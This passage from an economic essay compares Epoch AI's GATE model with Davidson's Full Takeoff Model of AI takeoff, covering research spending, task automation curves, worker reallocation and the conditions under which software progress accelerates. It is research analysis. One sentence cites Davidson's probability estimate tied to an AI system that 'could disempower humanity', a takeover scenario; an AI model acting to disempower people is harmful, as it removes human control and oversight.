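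In GATE, *A* never changes, so the economy would have no technological progress without AI, and AI raises output only by adding digital workers. Epoch admits that this omits AI's effect on research in general, which economists discuss a great deal, and that GATE's results may therefore be too conservative. Epoch omits the effect for computational reasons. If AI also raised *A*, growth would accelerate without bound under many parameter values and future consumption would become infinite, which makes the best path hard to define. The FTM also omits this effect, but its TFP does grow.

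Epoch AI says future versions of GATE will try to model productivity growth more realistically. None seems to have appeared since the original release in March 2025. The documentation still has the original equations and values of ρ, α and μ. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after the release, describes GATE without mentioning a new version.

### Research as something the economy buys

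The equations for research follow the standard law from the first section, with an extra factor Λ for physical limits:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H}=\theta_H H^{-\phi_H} I_H^{\lambda_H}\,\Lambda_H(H),\qquad \frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta_S S^{-\phi_S} I_S^{\lambda_S}\,\Lambda_S(S).$$

*H* is the number of operations per year that a dollar of new hardware provides, and *S* is software efficiency. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches its maximum. For example, if the maximum is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, Λ is one half when efficiency has risen 100-fold.

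The inputs $I_H$ and $I_S$ are amounts of money, in real dollars a year. Nothing in either equation refers to people, digital workers, chips or the automated share. The money comes from world product through the budget constraint

$$cL+I_K+I_Q+I_H+I_S\le Y,$$

where *c* is consumption per person, $I_K$ is investment in ordinary capital and $I_Q$ is investment in chips.

Economists call this a lab-equipment specification. The laboratory buys finished output and turns it into knowledge, whereas in many other growth models research employs scientists directly. Research still has a production function, but it is the one for goods. To see this, suppose the economy sets aside a share *s* of every input, including the same share of the people and digital workers at each task. Because the function has constant returns to scale, those inputs produce

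$$A\,(sT)^{1-\alpha-\mu}(sK)^{\alpha}(sF)^{\mu}=sY.$$

Spending a share *s* of world product on software research is therefore equivalent to moving that share of every input in the economy into research. The implied research team has the same mix of occupations as the world economy, including farm workers and lorry drivers. Capital receives 35% of the spending, and AI can do the same share of research tasks as of all tasks.

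GATE's single set of tasks rules out Davidson's assumption that AI automates research ahead of the rest of the economy. In GATE, an AI that could do nearly all programming but little else would help software research no more than it helped the average industry. Likewise, automating farm work would make algorithm research cheaper. Whether using one set of tasks weakens the feedback from AI to AI progress depends partly on how much the planner spends on research.

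GATE does not model experiments separately either. It uses effective compute only to train AI and to run it on labour tasks, and the only input to software research is spending, measured in units of general output. GATE therefore lacks the experimental bottleneck in Davidson's summary.

Epoch defends the simplification by saying that it avoids tracking the people and AI employed in research. Users who expect human researchers to be a bottleneck can lower λ. Epoch also argues that total spending becomes a better measure of research input as AI takes over more of the work. This argument is reasonable once AI can do everything, because programming and farm work then both depend on digital workers. It is less convincing while AI can do some kinds of work much better than others, which is the period a takeoff model is mostly about.

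### How much research a dollar buys

The defaults in Epoch AI's documentation are:

| | Hardware research | Software research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Starting growth in efficiency | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| λ/φ | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Maximum efficiency relative to start | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Epoch estimated the hardware budget from the research spending of five large chip companies, extended to about 100 firms. The software budget assumes 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. This counts only wages, although in the lab-equipment design the research budget also covers capital and AI. Epoch then chose θ so that each starting budget yields the starting growth rate.

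(The two growth rates are not quite comparable. Hardware's 27.5% is a continuous rate, with a doubling time of 2.5 years, while software's 70% matches Epoch's doubling time of 16 months only with annual compounding. As a continuous rate, 70% would double efficiency in 12 months.)

The hardware maximum comes from estimates of how energy-efficient today's kind of chip could become, combined with cheaper electricity. The software maximum is much more speculative. Epoch's most direct argument for it is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, and that another equal improvement seems more likely than not.

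The most consequential entry is λ. Epoch AI gets its default of 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 is an estimate for human labour from the unusually well-documented development of Stockfish, a chess program. The 0.35 adjusts for price effects, because extra money partly bids up the cost of research labour. Epoch then discusses a range for λ of 0.25 to 1, which doesn't include its own default.

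Because λ is so low, increasing research budgets speeds up progress only modestly. A tenfold increase raises the growth rate of efficiency by 38%. Spending on software research starts at about 0.005% of world product, and raising it a thousandfold would make software improve only 2.6 times as fast, even before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find or for physical limits. In an economy with half of tasks automated, 100 digital workers per person and capital held fixed, output is three times what it would be without automation. If research receives a constant share of output, its budget also triples, which speeds up software progress by 17%.

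Automating research should raise the factor for price effects. Good researchers are in limited supply today, so research grows proportionally less than spending. Digital workers would relax that limit. If AI made research labour available at a constant price, λ would rise towards 0.4, and a tenfold increase in the research budget would speed up progress 2.5-fold instead of 1.4-fold. GATE holds λ constant, so today's shortage of researchers persists in the model even when AI can do their jobs.

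Epoch has also published two incompatible sets of values for φ. The documentation's ratios imply a φ of 0.027 for hardware and 0.11 for software, while the parameter list that came with the model has 0.077 and 0.32. With λ at 0.14, the parameter list's values lower λ/φ to 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. The two sets seem to differ because Epoch applied the price factor to λ but not when calculating φ.

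This difference matters for reproducing the results. After software efficiency has risen tenfold, the φ term reduces the progress from a given budget by 23% with the documentation's value and by 52% with the other. The documentation lists the ratio λ/φ as an adjustable parameter, so the online version probably uses the documentation's values.

### The planner

GATE's planner chooses the path of spending that maximises

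$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\;\frac{c^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt.$$

β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default, and $g_L$ is population growth, 0.25%. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, fixes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At that value an extra dollar is worth about 2.7 times less to someone who consumes twice as much, so the planner hesitates to make people save for much richer descendants. Epoch based η on studies of how readily households shift consumption over time, and β on the discount rates that governments in developed countries use.

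The best argument for GATE's structure is that the planner chooses investment based on what it would achieve, whereas Davidson has to assume spending. If a user makes AI less capable or chips harder to produce, the model recalculates every budget, including those for research. Users can therefore study effects of taxes, subsidies and limits on training runs that a fixed spending schedule would miss.

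This adds computation, which the single set of tasks keeps manageable. For each year, the solver must find four independent shares of output and one split of compute between training and running AI. Epoch optimises over roughly 160 years, so the solver must find about 800 numbers in total. Given those numbers, standard conditions for efficient allocation determine how many people and how much runtime compute go to each task, so the solver doesn't have to search for these allocations too.

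If Epoch had given hardware and software research their own tasks, the planner would also have to divide people, capital and runtime compute among three sectors. By a rough count, the free choices per year would rise from five to nine, although cost minimisation could determine some of them. Epoch AI already calls its solver a clunky variant of gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps, and says that some optional features make it unstable. The documentation also warns of unreliable results for certain parameter values. A three-sector GATE with an optimising planner may be possible, but it would be considerably harder to run in a web browser.

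The planner is also unrealistically well informed. By default, it knows in advance that AI will automate every task and how much compute that will take, and it invests accordingly from the first year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's initial investment can differ a lot from current investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the growth under default settings "far too aggressive to be plausible". An optional feature lets the planner doubt that full automation is possible, which reduces early investment. GATE uses a theory to determine spending where Davidson uses guesses, but at its default settings the theory matches current spending poorly.

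Two other features change how much is spent on research. The first is a surcharge on expanding the chip stock quickly. At Epoch's defaults, adding half of the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the list price of the chips, and adding the equivalent of the whole stock costs ten times. Research spending has no such surcharge. Better hardware lowers the price of each new operation, but the same multiple still applies. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, so the planner can gain compute without paying the surcharge. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, called this difference between hardware and software critical for the dynamics of investment and, to his knowledge, new.

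The other feature is the research wedge, which users can switch on. Firms that pay for research capture only part of its benefit, while a planner counts all of it and so spends more than a market would. The wedge corrects for this by making the planner treat research spending as if it were smaller, by a factor of 8 by default. With λ at 0.14, dividing spending by 8 lowers the growth the planner expects from it by only a quarter. Epoch's printed formula for the marginal return omits a division by the wedge, so taken literally, it would make a bigger wedge increase the incentive to do research. Epoch's accounts also differ on whether the wedge changes only the planner's beliefs or actually makes research less productive.

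Golub wants Epoch to do much more with such wedges. He points out that, with sufficiently complete markets, a competitive economy would make the same choices as the planner except where research has side effects on others. He is also unsure that markets do too little AI research, because some of its side effects are harmful, such as loss of control over weapons, and companies don't pay for those harms. If the harms are large enough, the right correction would reduce research below the market level, whereas GATE's wedge only lowers the planner's spending towards that level.

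### Fixed substitution and accumulated labour

Golub's main criticism of the production function is that ρ never changes. He accepts that the CES function already makes people and machines complements when they do different tasks. But he expects the relationship to shift as AI improves, and he cites Ide and Talamàs (2025) on how it might. AI that does routine work can make an experienced professional more valuable, and a better AI might later supervise or replace that professional. He suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions would not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

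GATE can represent part of his example, since the professional's tasks can pass from people to AI as *f* rises. It can't represent AI making a person better at a task the person still does. Epoch also lists the single constant ρ as a limitation, and would like to add complementarity between labour, capital and the fixed factor. That addition might matter more, because the Cobb-Douglas function lets the composite make up for any shortage of capital, whatever the value of ρ.

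Golub also disagrees with Epoch's description of AI as labour that an economy can accumulate. In his view, the economy accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment, and a digital worker is just a program that someone can start or stop. GATE's equations support this view, because chips, software efficiency and the largest training run carry over from one year to the next, while the number of digital workers depends each year on how the planner uses those resources.

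Epoch calls the phrase a metaphor, and a different label would change how readers interpret GATE's output figures but not the figures themselves. At the default settings, the composite always earns 65% of income, which resembles labour's share in a rich country today. As automation nears completion, though, almost all of that 65% goes to the owners of the chips and software.

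## How people and computers are assigned to tasks

In both models, AI takes over a task in the same three steps. First, developers complete a training run large enough to make the task feasible. Then some of the world's compute goes to running AI on the task. Finally, people move to other tasks once there is enough AI to make the move worthwhile. The FTM and GATE use different formulas for these steps but rest on the same assumptions, which have attracted most of the criticism.

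### Which tasks a training run unlocks

Davidson works backwards from full automation. His median guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take $10^{36}$ 2020-FLOP. He started from the biological anchors estimate of $10^{35}$ for AI that transforms the economy, and multiplied it by ten because doing every task is harder. He then picks the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio between the training requirements for full automation and for 20% of tasks.

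There is little evidence on the size of the gap. In mid-2022 the largest training run had used about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and Davidson judged that AI was nowhere near doing 20% of cognitive work. He therefore put the 20% requirement above $10^{27}$ FLOP and probably above $10^{28}$, which allows a gap of eight or nine orders of magnitude. One argument for a large gap is that feedback may take much longer on harder tasks. If developers could tell within a second whether an AI had done an easy task well, but needed a year for the hardest ones, that difference alone would account for more than seven orders of magnitude, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson expects the real difference to be smaller, and his best guess for the gap in the simulation is four orders of magnitude.

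The simulation needs a training requirement for every share of tasks and derives them all from these two numbers. Let $C^*$ be the requirement for all tasks and *u* the seventh root of the gap. The requirements at selected shares are then

$$C_{50}=\frac{C^*}{u^{4}},\quad C_{20}=\frac{C^*}{u^{7}},\quad C_{10}=\frac{C^*}{u^{8.5}},\quad C_{5}=\frac{C^*}{u^{9.5}},\quad C_{0}=\frac{C^*}{u^{10.5}},$$

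and the logarithm of the requirement follows a straight line between neighbouring points. Davidson calls the method "pretty hacky". He wanted each tenfold increase in training to unlock more tasks than the last, because recent increases had unlocked very few.

The formula also makes the stretch from the first tasks to 20% half as wide, in orders of magnitude, as the stretch from 20% to 100%. Davidson suspects that the early stretch is at least as wide as the later one. But suppose full automation took $10^{30}$ and the gap between 20% and 100% was four orders of magnitude. An equally wide early stretch would put the first 1% of tasks at about $10^{22}$, which developers had already passed. AI could then have added far more than $500 billion a year to the world economy by 2022, but its revenue at the time was between $10 billion and $100 billion. Davidson's narrower stretch has the practical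 advantage of letting users enter large gaps without contradicting AI's actual revenue, though this isn't evidence that the shape is right.

Epoch AI keeps the gap and simplifies the curve. If *C* is the effective compute behind the best AI system and Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude, the automated share in *GATE* is

$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C\le C^*/10^{\Delta}\\[4pt] f_0+(1-f_0)\left(1-\dfrac{\log_{10}(C^*/C)}{\Delta}\right) & \text{if } C^*/10^{\Delta}<C\le C^*\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C>C^*,\end{cases}$$

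where $f_0$ is the share that AI can already do at the start, 10% by default. Between the two limits, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same share of tasks, $(1-f_0)/\Delta$. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, that is 22.5 percentage points.

GATE's gap starts from 10% of tasks and Davidson's from 20%, so the same number implies different curves. Giving both models the same requirements at 10% and 100%, and setting aside the different base years of their compute units, allows a fairer comparison:

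| Share of tasks | FTM, $C^*=10^{36}$ and gap of $10^4$ | GATE with matching end points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{31.1}$ | $10^{31.1}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32.0}$ | $10^{31.7}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ | $10^{33.3}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{36}$ |

The curves differ by less than half an order of magnitude, which is under a year of progress at the 110% growth rate in Davidson's illustration, so above 10% automation the choice of curve matters much less than the choice of end points. The percentages aren't quite comparable, though, because GATE's first 10% are tasks that machines already do. At 50% automation in GATE, AI has therefore taken over about 44% of the work people did at the start, including physical work.

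In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, machines can perform tasks up to a complexity threshold, *I*, which grows exponentially. If Φ(*i*) is the fraction of tasks with a complexity of at most *i*, the automated share is Φ(*I*). GATE's function is equivalent to spreading tasks evenly over the logarithm of compute between two limits. Korinek and Suh also try distributions without an upper limit. In a Pareto distribution, the share of tasks above complexity *i* falls as a power of *i*, so machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year and never automate them all. Wages can then rise forever if the tail of hard tasks is thick enough. With an upper limit, which Korinek and Suh justify by the brain's finite computing capacity, full automation arrives in finite time and wages collapse. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both assume an upper limit. Korinek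 and Suh measure complexity by the compute needed to carry out a task, so their model has no separate training requirement.

### Counting tasks by what they earned in 2020

Davidson's percentages weight each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. If someone earning $40 an hour spent an hour a day on email, that added $40 a day to email's weight. He also gives a more exact definition based on output, in which a task's weight is *x* if doing 1% more of it would raise GDP by *x*%. The two definitions should agree if the economy allocates its inputs efficiently. He fixes the weights at their 2020 values because the Baumol effect would otherwise shrink a task's weight once AI had automated it.

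One objection to fixed weights is that machines have probably taken over more than 70% of the work people did in 1700, yet explosive growth never followed. Davidson replies that the effect on growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. In the growth models he has seen, automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold rise is less than 1% growth a year over 300 years, but about 26% a year over ten. He also expects AI to go on to automate everything, which no earlier technology did.

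The weights also explain why tasks can enter the FTM's production functions equally. Each task is a slice of the 2020 economy with the same value, which might be part of one well-paid job or a chore common to many badly paid ones. Unequal slices would add little, because the model depends on how much value lies below each training requirement, which the curve already describes. Epoch gives no comparable definition for GATE, where tasks enter the composite symmetrically and start with equal numbers of workers.

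### Turning compute into digital workers

Davidson says that AI can "readily perform" a task if adapting the AI and the workflow would be profitable and would take an organisation that prioritised it less than a year. For the task to count as automated, there must also be enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write slightly more than a billion equally useful ones. As automation proceeds, more compute is needed to automate each remaining task, because people who leave automated tasks move to the remaining ones and add to the number of workers AI must replace.

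Davidson leaves cost out of the definition. At 2022 prices, a chip that performed $10^{14}$ operations a second rented for about a dollar an hour, so matching a standard estimate of the brain's computation, $10^{15}$ operations a second, would have cost about $10 an hour. But his central estimate for matching a person at the hardest task is $10^{17}$ 2020-FLOP a second, which would have cost about $1,000 an hour. Even after the sixfold productivity bonus he gives AI in goods production, that is well above most wages. Costs would fall a hundredfold in about nine years if hardware and software efficiency each kept growing at the roughly 25% a year that his figures imply for the recent past. Leaving out cost is therefore safe if full automation is a decade away, but doubtful if it comes much sooner.

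Easier tasks need less runtime compute. Davidson's central estimate for 20% automation is $10^{15}$ 2020-FLOP per second, so runtime requirements span two orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation, while training requirements span four. He gives two reasons for the narrower range. A model that takes ten times more compute to run typically takes about a hundred times more to train, and slow feedback increases the compute needed for training but not for running.

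*GATE* has a formula for the runtime requirement, which determines how many digital workers a task's compute provides. If $c_i$ is the training requirement of task *i* and $C_{\text{train}}$ the largest training run so far,

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{c_i}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{m}\times 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}.$$

The first factor is a multiplier that raises the compute needed to run a digital worker when the model is too small for the task. With *m* at 1, a task that called for a training run ten times larger than any so far would need ten times as much compute per digital worker. The second factor is the minimum compute needed to run a digital worker, which grows exponentially from the easiest task to the hardest.

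GATE caps the extra runtime compute that can make up for too little training, and people keep doing the tasks that would exceed the cap. If *m* were 1 and the cap 100, AI could do tasks that required training runs up to 100 times larger than the largest one so far. In the example with a gap of four orders of magnitude, that would add 45 percentage points to the automated share. *C* in the automation function is therefore the size of the largest run after this adjustment. When AI can first do a task, it needs a lot of runtime compute, and it needs less as training runs grow. Davidson also tries a version in which runtime compute can make up for too little training, and finds that AI automates software research much earlier, because runtime compute is so plentiful relative to the small number of researchers.

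Training and running AI compete for the same chips. GATE's planner chooses how to divide them, knowing that more training means fewer digital workers now but lets AI do more tasks later, and do hard tasks with less compute. In the FTM, the largest training run's share of the world's compute follows a preset path, up to a limit of about 10%.

Compute for running AI still has to be divided among the automated tasks. An efficient planner moves it between tasks until the last unit adds equally to the composite everywhere. If only AI does the automated tasks, this happens when $N_i^{\rho-1}/R_i$ is the same for all of them, which gives

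$$N_i\propto R_i^{-\sigma},\qquad \text{compute for task } i\propto R_i^{\,1-\sigma}.$$

At ρ = −0.5, σ is two-thirds. If one task needs 100 times as much compute per digital worker as another, it gets 4.6 times as much compute in total but only about 1/22 as many digital workers. The automated tasks that need the most compute can therefore also limit output, though much less than tasks AI cannot do at all.

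### Where the displaced people go

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and 100 people, ten on each task, with ρ at −0.5. AI learns to do five of the tasks, and there are 1,000 digital workers, 200 on each of those five. All five take the same amount of compute per digital worker.

If people can move freely, the 50 who worked on the automated tasks join the other 50, and each remaining task has 20 people. Output of the automated tasks is 20 times what it was, output of the others is twice what it was, and the composite rises by a factor of

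$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot 20^{-0.5}+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-0.5}\right)^{-2}\approx 4.6.$$

If people on the automated tasks cannot move to the remaining ones, the 2 becomes a 1 and the composite rises about 2.7-fold. The incentive to move is strong because, before anyone does, an extra person would add 89 times as much on a remaining task as on an automated one.

Increasing the number of digital workers or the share of tasks gives

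| Tasks automated | 1,000 digital workers, free movement | 1,000 digital workers, no movement | Unlimited, free movement | Unlimited, no movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 7.3 | 1,000 | 100 |

People all leave the automated tasks only if there are enough digital workers. With half the tasks automated, this takes 100 digital workers, which puts 20 of them on each automated task and 20 people on each remaining task. With only 60, some people would stay, every task would have 16 workers, and the composite would rise 1.6-fold, with each digital worker worth exactly one person.

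Complete replacement takes at least *f*/(1−*f*) digital workers per person, which is one at 50% automation, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. Korinek and Suh find the same switch by holding the stock of machines fixed and raising the automated share. Beyond a certain share, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and wages drop to what a machine earns. With 1,000 digital workers and 100 people, that share is about 91%.

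The FTM assumes that workers can move freely between tasks. GATE does too by default, but users can choose the opposite extreme, in which each worker's skills fit a single task. Epoch offers no intermediate option because the planner would then have to consider which tasks AI will take over next when assigning workers. Epoch says the choice typically has modest effects on the path of output. The table shows that the effects aren't always small, so Epoch's claim is more plausible if automation passes quickly through the middle stages. Once AI can do every task, free movement and no movement give the same result.

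Davidson concedes that instant reallocation is unrealistic. He thinks the assumption is reasonable for tools that take over part of a job, such as coding assistants, but not for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as lorry driving. Slower reallocation would lengthen takeoff, but he expects the problem to be bigger in the general economy than in AI research, where he doubts that AI will eliminate particular jobs. A researcher who no longer writes code can design experiments instead. Since takeoff in his model depends mostly on AI research, he doesn't think modelling reallocation more realistically would change takeoff speed much.

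Davidson's defence seems right for his measures of AI capability but less so for his forecasts of world product, which depend on what happens to the drivers. Epoch can't make the same defence, because research in GATE draws on the output of the whole economy, including every slow-moving occupation.

### Can work be divided into a fixed list?

Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that technology only recombines existing tasks, in response to the objection that it creates new work. Their tasks are much smaller than those in O\*NET, the US database of occupations, where "conduct research on economic issues" is a single task. For example, they break prompt engineering into deciding on an output, writing a prompt, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do before generative AI existed.

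Dividing a job into small tasks describes its parts well but leaves out how they fit together. Korinek and Suh break teaching into planning, lecturing, answering questions and grading, and add that the teacher has to keep track of the plan throughout, which is hard to separate from the other tasks. If a person has to follow everything the AI does in order to contribute one task, automating the others saves much less time than a count of tasks would suggest. Tasks this small also have no wages of their own, so Davidson's weights would depend on a lot of guesswork. He accepts that the share of automated tasks will be very hard to measure, and says a sceptic can treat it as an arbitrary scale running from today's AI to AI that can do everything.

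He also thinks the objection about new tasks "has some force". He advises anyone who expects many new tasks that AI can't do to lower ρ, so that automated tasks lose importance faster, and to include the new tasks in the training requirement for full automation. But which new tasks exist by full automation depends on how long the transition takes, which the model is supposed to calculate. The 2020 list of tasks will still be nearly complete if the transition takes two years, but if it takes thirty, the user has to forecast three decades of new work before running the simulation.

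Davidson also recommends raising ρ to account for new ways of working that AI may make possible. Someone who expects both new human tasks and new uses for AI would therefore have to adjust ρ in opposite directions, with no basis for choosing the size of either adjustment. ρ would then no longer measure how well tasks substitute for each other, so economists' estimates of substitution could not help to set it.

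Automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes the next task easier to automate. Davidson agrees, and says a better model would lower the training requirement for automating 30% of tasks once AI had been able to do 20% for a few years. He expects this would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. In a very fast takeoff, the work around the last tasks would not have changed yet, so those tasks would need more training. A very slow takeoff would speed up because each round of automation would make the next easier. He leaves the effect out because it is small compared with the uncertainty in his estimates of training requirements.

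### One order of difficulty

Both models put tasks in a single order from easiest to hardest to automate. This is not very restrictive if compute is all that AI lacks, because tasks can then be sorted by how much compute they need. The order fails when something else is scarce. For example, neither model includes data, but if the later tasks lacked good training data, automation could stall for years even though those tasks needed only modest compute.

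GATE's ordered list of tasks also fails when training compute and running compute don't rise together. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, has about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1, so a single pass through either network takes a similar amount of compute. But training AlphaStar took more than 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-1. In GATE, a task further along the list needs more compute to train for and normally more to run, so the list can't represent a pair like this.

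In the FTM, raising the training requirement for full automation can lower the requirement for some of the first tasks. Davidson puts the requirement at $10^{36}$ 2020-FLOP for full automation and $10^{32}$ for 20% of tasks. Raising the first figure to $10^{39}$ while keeping the second fixed widens the gap between them to seven orders of magnitude and increases *u* from 3.7 to 10. The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, from $10^{30.6}$ to $10^{29.5}$. In the simulation, AI reaches 6% automation, the point at which Davidson assumes investors recognize AI's potential, about two and a half years sooner.

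Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they probably are below it too. That is reasonable if a single cause spreads out the whole list, such as AI improving only slowly as training runs grow. It is much less reasonable if the new information concerns only the hardest tasks, for example that they need long training by trial and error. Defining the early requirements as fractions of the 20% requirement would fix the curve, because they would no longer depend on the gap. GATE already avoids the problem, because raising $C^*$ and widening the gap to keep the starting threshold in place makes every task above the threshold harder and none easier.

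## Whether AI speeds research directly or through total output

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do research tasks is used in research, so software research gains labour even if the rest of the economy does not grow. GATE has no research workforce that AI could add to, so research spending can grow only if output grows or the planner gives research a larger share of it.

The FTM also has this indirect channel, because higher world product pays for more chips. The models differ in whether AI also speeds research directly.

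### What ten times the compute does

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and effective compute rises tenfold, while capital and the number of people stay the same. In Davidson's Cobb-Douglas equation for software research, the exponent on AI labour equals the automated share, so research input rises by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. In GATE, if ρ is close to zero, the task composite rises by the same factor. But output depends on the composite only to the power $\kappa = 1-\alpha-\mu$, which is 0.65 by default, so output rises by a factor of

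$$10^{0.5\times 0.65}\approx 2.1.$$

With κ at 0.6, which is what a fixed factor with an exponent of 0.05 would give, the factor is 2.0. (Epoch AI doesn't allow ρ above −0.2, so this is a limiting case. At lower values the extra compute usually adds less in both models, but the gain in output is still the gain in the composite to the power κ.)

So if research keeps a constant share of output, its budget roughly doubles in GATE while research input triples in the FTM. The planner could close that gap by raising research's share of output by half, at almost no cost because the share starts so small. Davidson's figures also suggest that money will be plentiful. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of his findings, he estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output, 500 times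 his figure of roughly $20 billion a year for spending on AI software research.

The models differ more in how much research the money buys. GATE's λ of 0.14 includes a deduction because extra spending bids up the price of scarce researchers. In the example, GATE's tenfold rise in compute would speed up software progress by 11%. Putting the AI labour directly into research with the same λ would raise that to 17%, and also using a λ of 0.4, Epoch's estimate for labour before the deduction, would raise it to 58%. So most of the gap between 11% and 58% comes from the deduction, and only a little from capital's place in GATE's production function.

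The deduction makes sense for human researchers but not for AI researchers. Davidson points out that new talent may take years to contribute at the frontier, especially in hardware. But a company that has trained an AI researcher can run more copies as soon as it has the compute.

Davidson guesses that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy would, conservatively, have automated 20% of those in AI research and made progress there about 1.3 times as fast. If it had automated 40% of research tasks, the factor would be about 1.8. These guesses are modest, just above the 1.25 and 1.67 that the task model gives when AI does only enough of its own tasks to keep pace with the rest. In his simulations, automation still cuts the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5, because the speed-up grows as AI takes over more research. In GATE, a 1.3-fold rise in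 the task composite would make software improve only about 2% faster if capital and research's share of output stayed the same.

GATE cannot represent a case in which AI speeds up research with little effect on world output. This could happen if companies used their strongest new models to develop the next ones instead of selling access to them. Davidson thinks leading companies may prefer to do this if it would speed up their own progress. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work in AI research, before some AI system could disempower humanity. His estimate isn't higher partly because companies would still want revenue from the easiest commercial uses and the investment that revenue attracts.

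### When software progress feeds itself

In the long run, a faster start matters less than whether each software improvement makes the next one come sooner. The conditions for this are easy to compare at full automation. The derivation below uses only the research law and production functions from Davidson's and Epoch AI's models, but the derivation itself is not theirs.

Suppose AI can do every task, the stock of chips is fixed, and a constant fraction of the chips runs digital workers. The number of digital workers is then proportional to software efficiency, *S*. Suppose also that they far outnumber people, so we can ignore human labour. The substitution parameter between tasks drops out too, because no human tasks remain to limit output from the others. By the research law, software efficiency grows at the rate $\theta S^{-\phi}I^{\lambda}$.

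If AI does the research directly, research input *I* is proportional to *S*, so

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}\propto S^{\lambda-\phi}.$$

If λ/φ is greater than 1, software's growth rate rises as software improves. If the ratio equals 1, software grows exponentially. If it is below 1, software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

Now suppose the economy buys research with a fixed share of output. If ordinary capital is also fixed, output is proportional to $S^{\kappa}$, and so is research spending. This gives

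$$\frac{\dot S}{S}\propto S^{\kappa\lambda-\phi},\qquad\text{which rises with } S \text{ if } \frac{\lambda}{\phi}>\frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The threshold is about 1.54 with GATE's default κ of 0.65, and 1.67 if κ is 0.6. It is higher than in the direct case because some of the value of output comes from capital, and better software doesn't add capital.

In the long run, though, part of the extra output goes into buildings and machinery. At the new bar growth is steady, so capital grows as fast as output. Putting *K* proportional to *Y* into GATE's production function gives

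$$Y\propto S^{\kappa/(1-\alpha)},\qquad\text{and the bar becomes}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\phi}>\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\mu}.$$

If there is no fixed factor, μ is zero and the threshold is 1 again. A fixed factor such as land keeps the threshold slightly above 1, because the economy can't produce more of it.

| How software research gets its input | Bar for λ/φ, no fixed factor (κ = 0.65) | Bar for λ/φ, fixed factor with exponent 0.05 (κ = 0.6) |
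|---|---|---|
| AI does the research | 1 | 1 |
| A fixed share of output, capital fixed | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| A fixed share of output, capital keeps pace | 1 | 1.08 |

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a related result for whole economies. In standard research-based growth models, reinvestment generally produces explosive growth once it can increase the stock of labour. Capital accumulation has the same effect here because it removes an input that would otherwise grow more slowly than the others.

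But capital takes time to accumulate. *GATE* starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and $110 trillion of annual output. Suppose output suddenly quadrupled and the planner invested 27% of it in ordinary capital, which is the world's current saving rate. With GATE's depreciation and its surcharge on rapid investment, the capital stock would take between five and six years to double. Software efficiency would double about four times over that period at its current pace. (The surcharge delays capital but doesn't change the long-run bar, since capital still ends up growing as fast as output.) So the bar with fixed capital is more relevant to GATE for the first few years of a takeoff.

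Davidson's central value of λ/φ for software, 1.25, lies between the two bars. At that value, software progress would accelerate if AI did the research directly with a fixed number of chips, but if the economy bought research with output, progress would slow down until capital began to catch up. Epoch's documentation uses the same 1.25. Its parameter list implies 0.44, which is below every bar in the table, but that figure includes the deduction for scarce researchers, which should mostly disappear at full automation.

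Partial automation can raise the λ/φ threshold for direct research. Near the Cobb-Douglas limit, with the automated share held at *f*, the threshold is 1/*f*, so a λ/φ of 1.25 is enough only once AI does more than 80% of research tasks. Experiments that need physical chips, which work like capital in GATE, can also raise the threshold. If these experiments made up more than a fifth of software research, 1.25 would not be enough even with full automation.

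Research progress just above the threshold for acceleration differs little from progress just below it. With λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, a tenfold improvement in software would make direct research progress about 20% faster. If research were instead funded from total output and capital stayed fixed, progress would be about 13% slower. Someone watching for a year or two might not be able to tell which path was speeding up and which was slowing down.

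### Physical limits and better chips

GATE's limit on software efficiency offsets this acceleration. At Epoch's default maximum, a 1% improvement in software at the start lowers the limiting factor Λ by about 0.11%. Under direct research with the same λ and φ, the same improvement raises the growth rate by only 0.08% before the limit is applied. The limit's effect is therefore larger from the start, and software progress would never accelerate through either channel with a fixed stock of chips.

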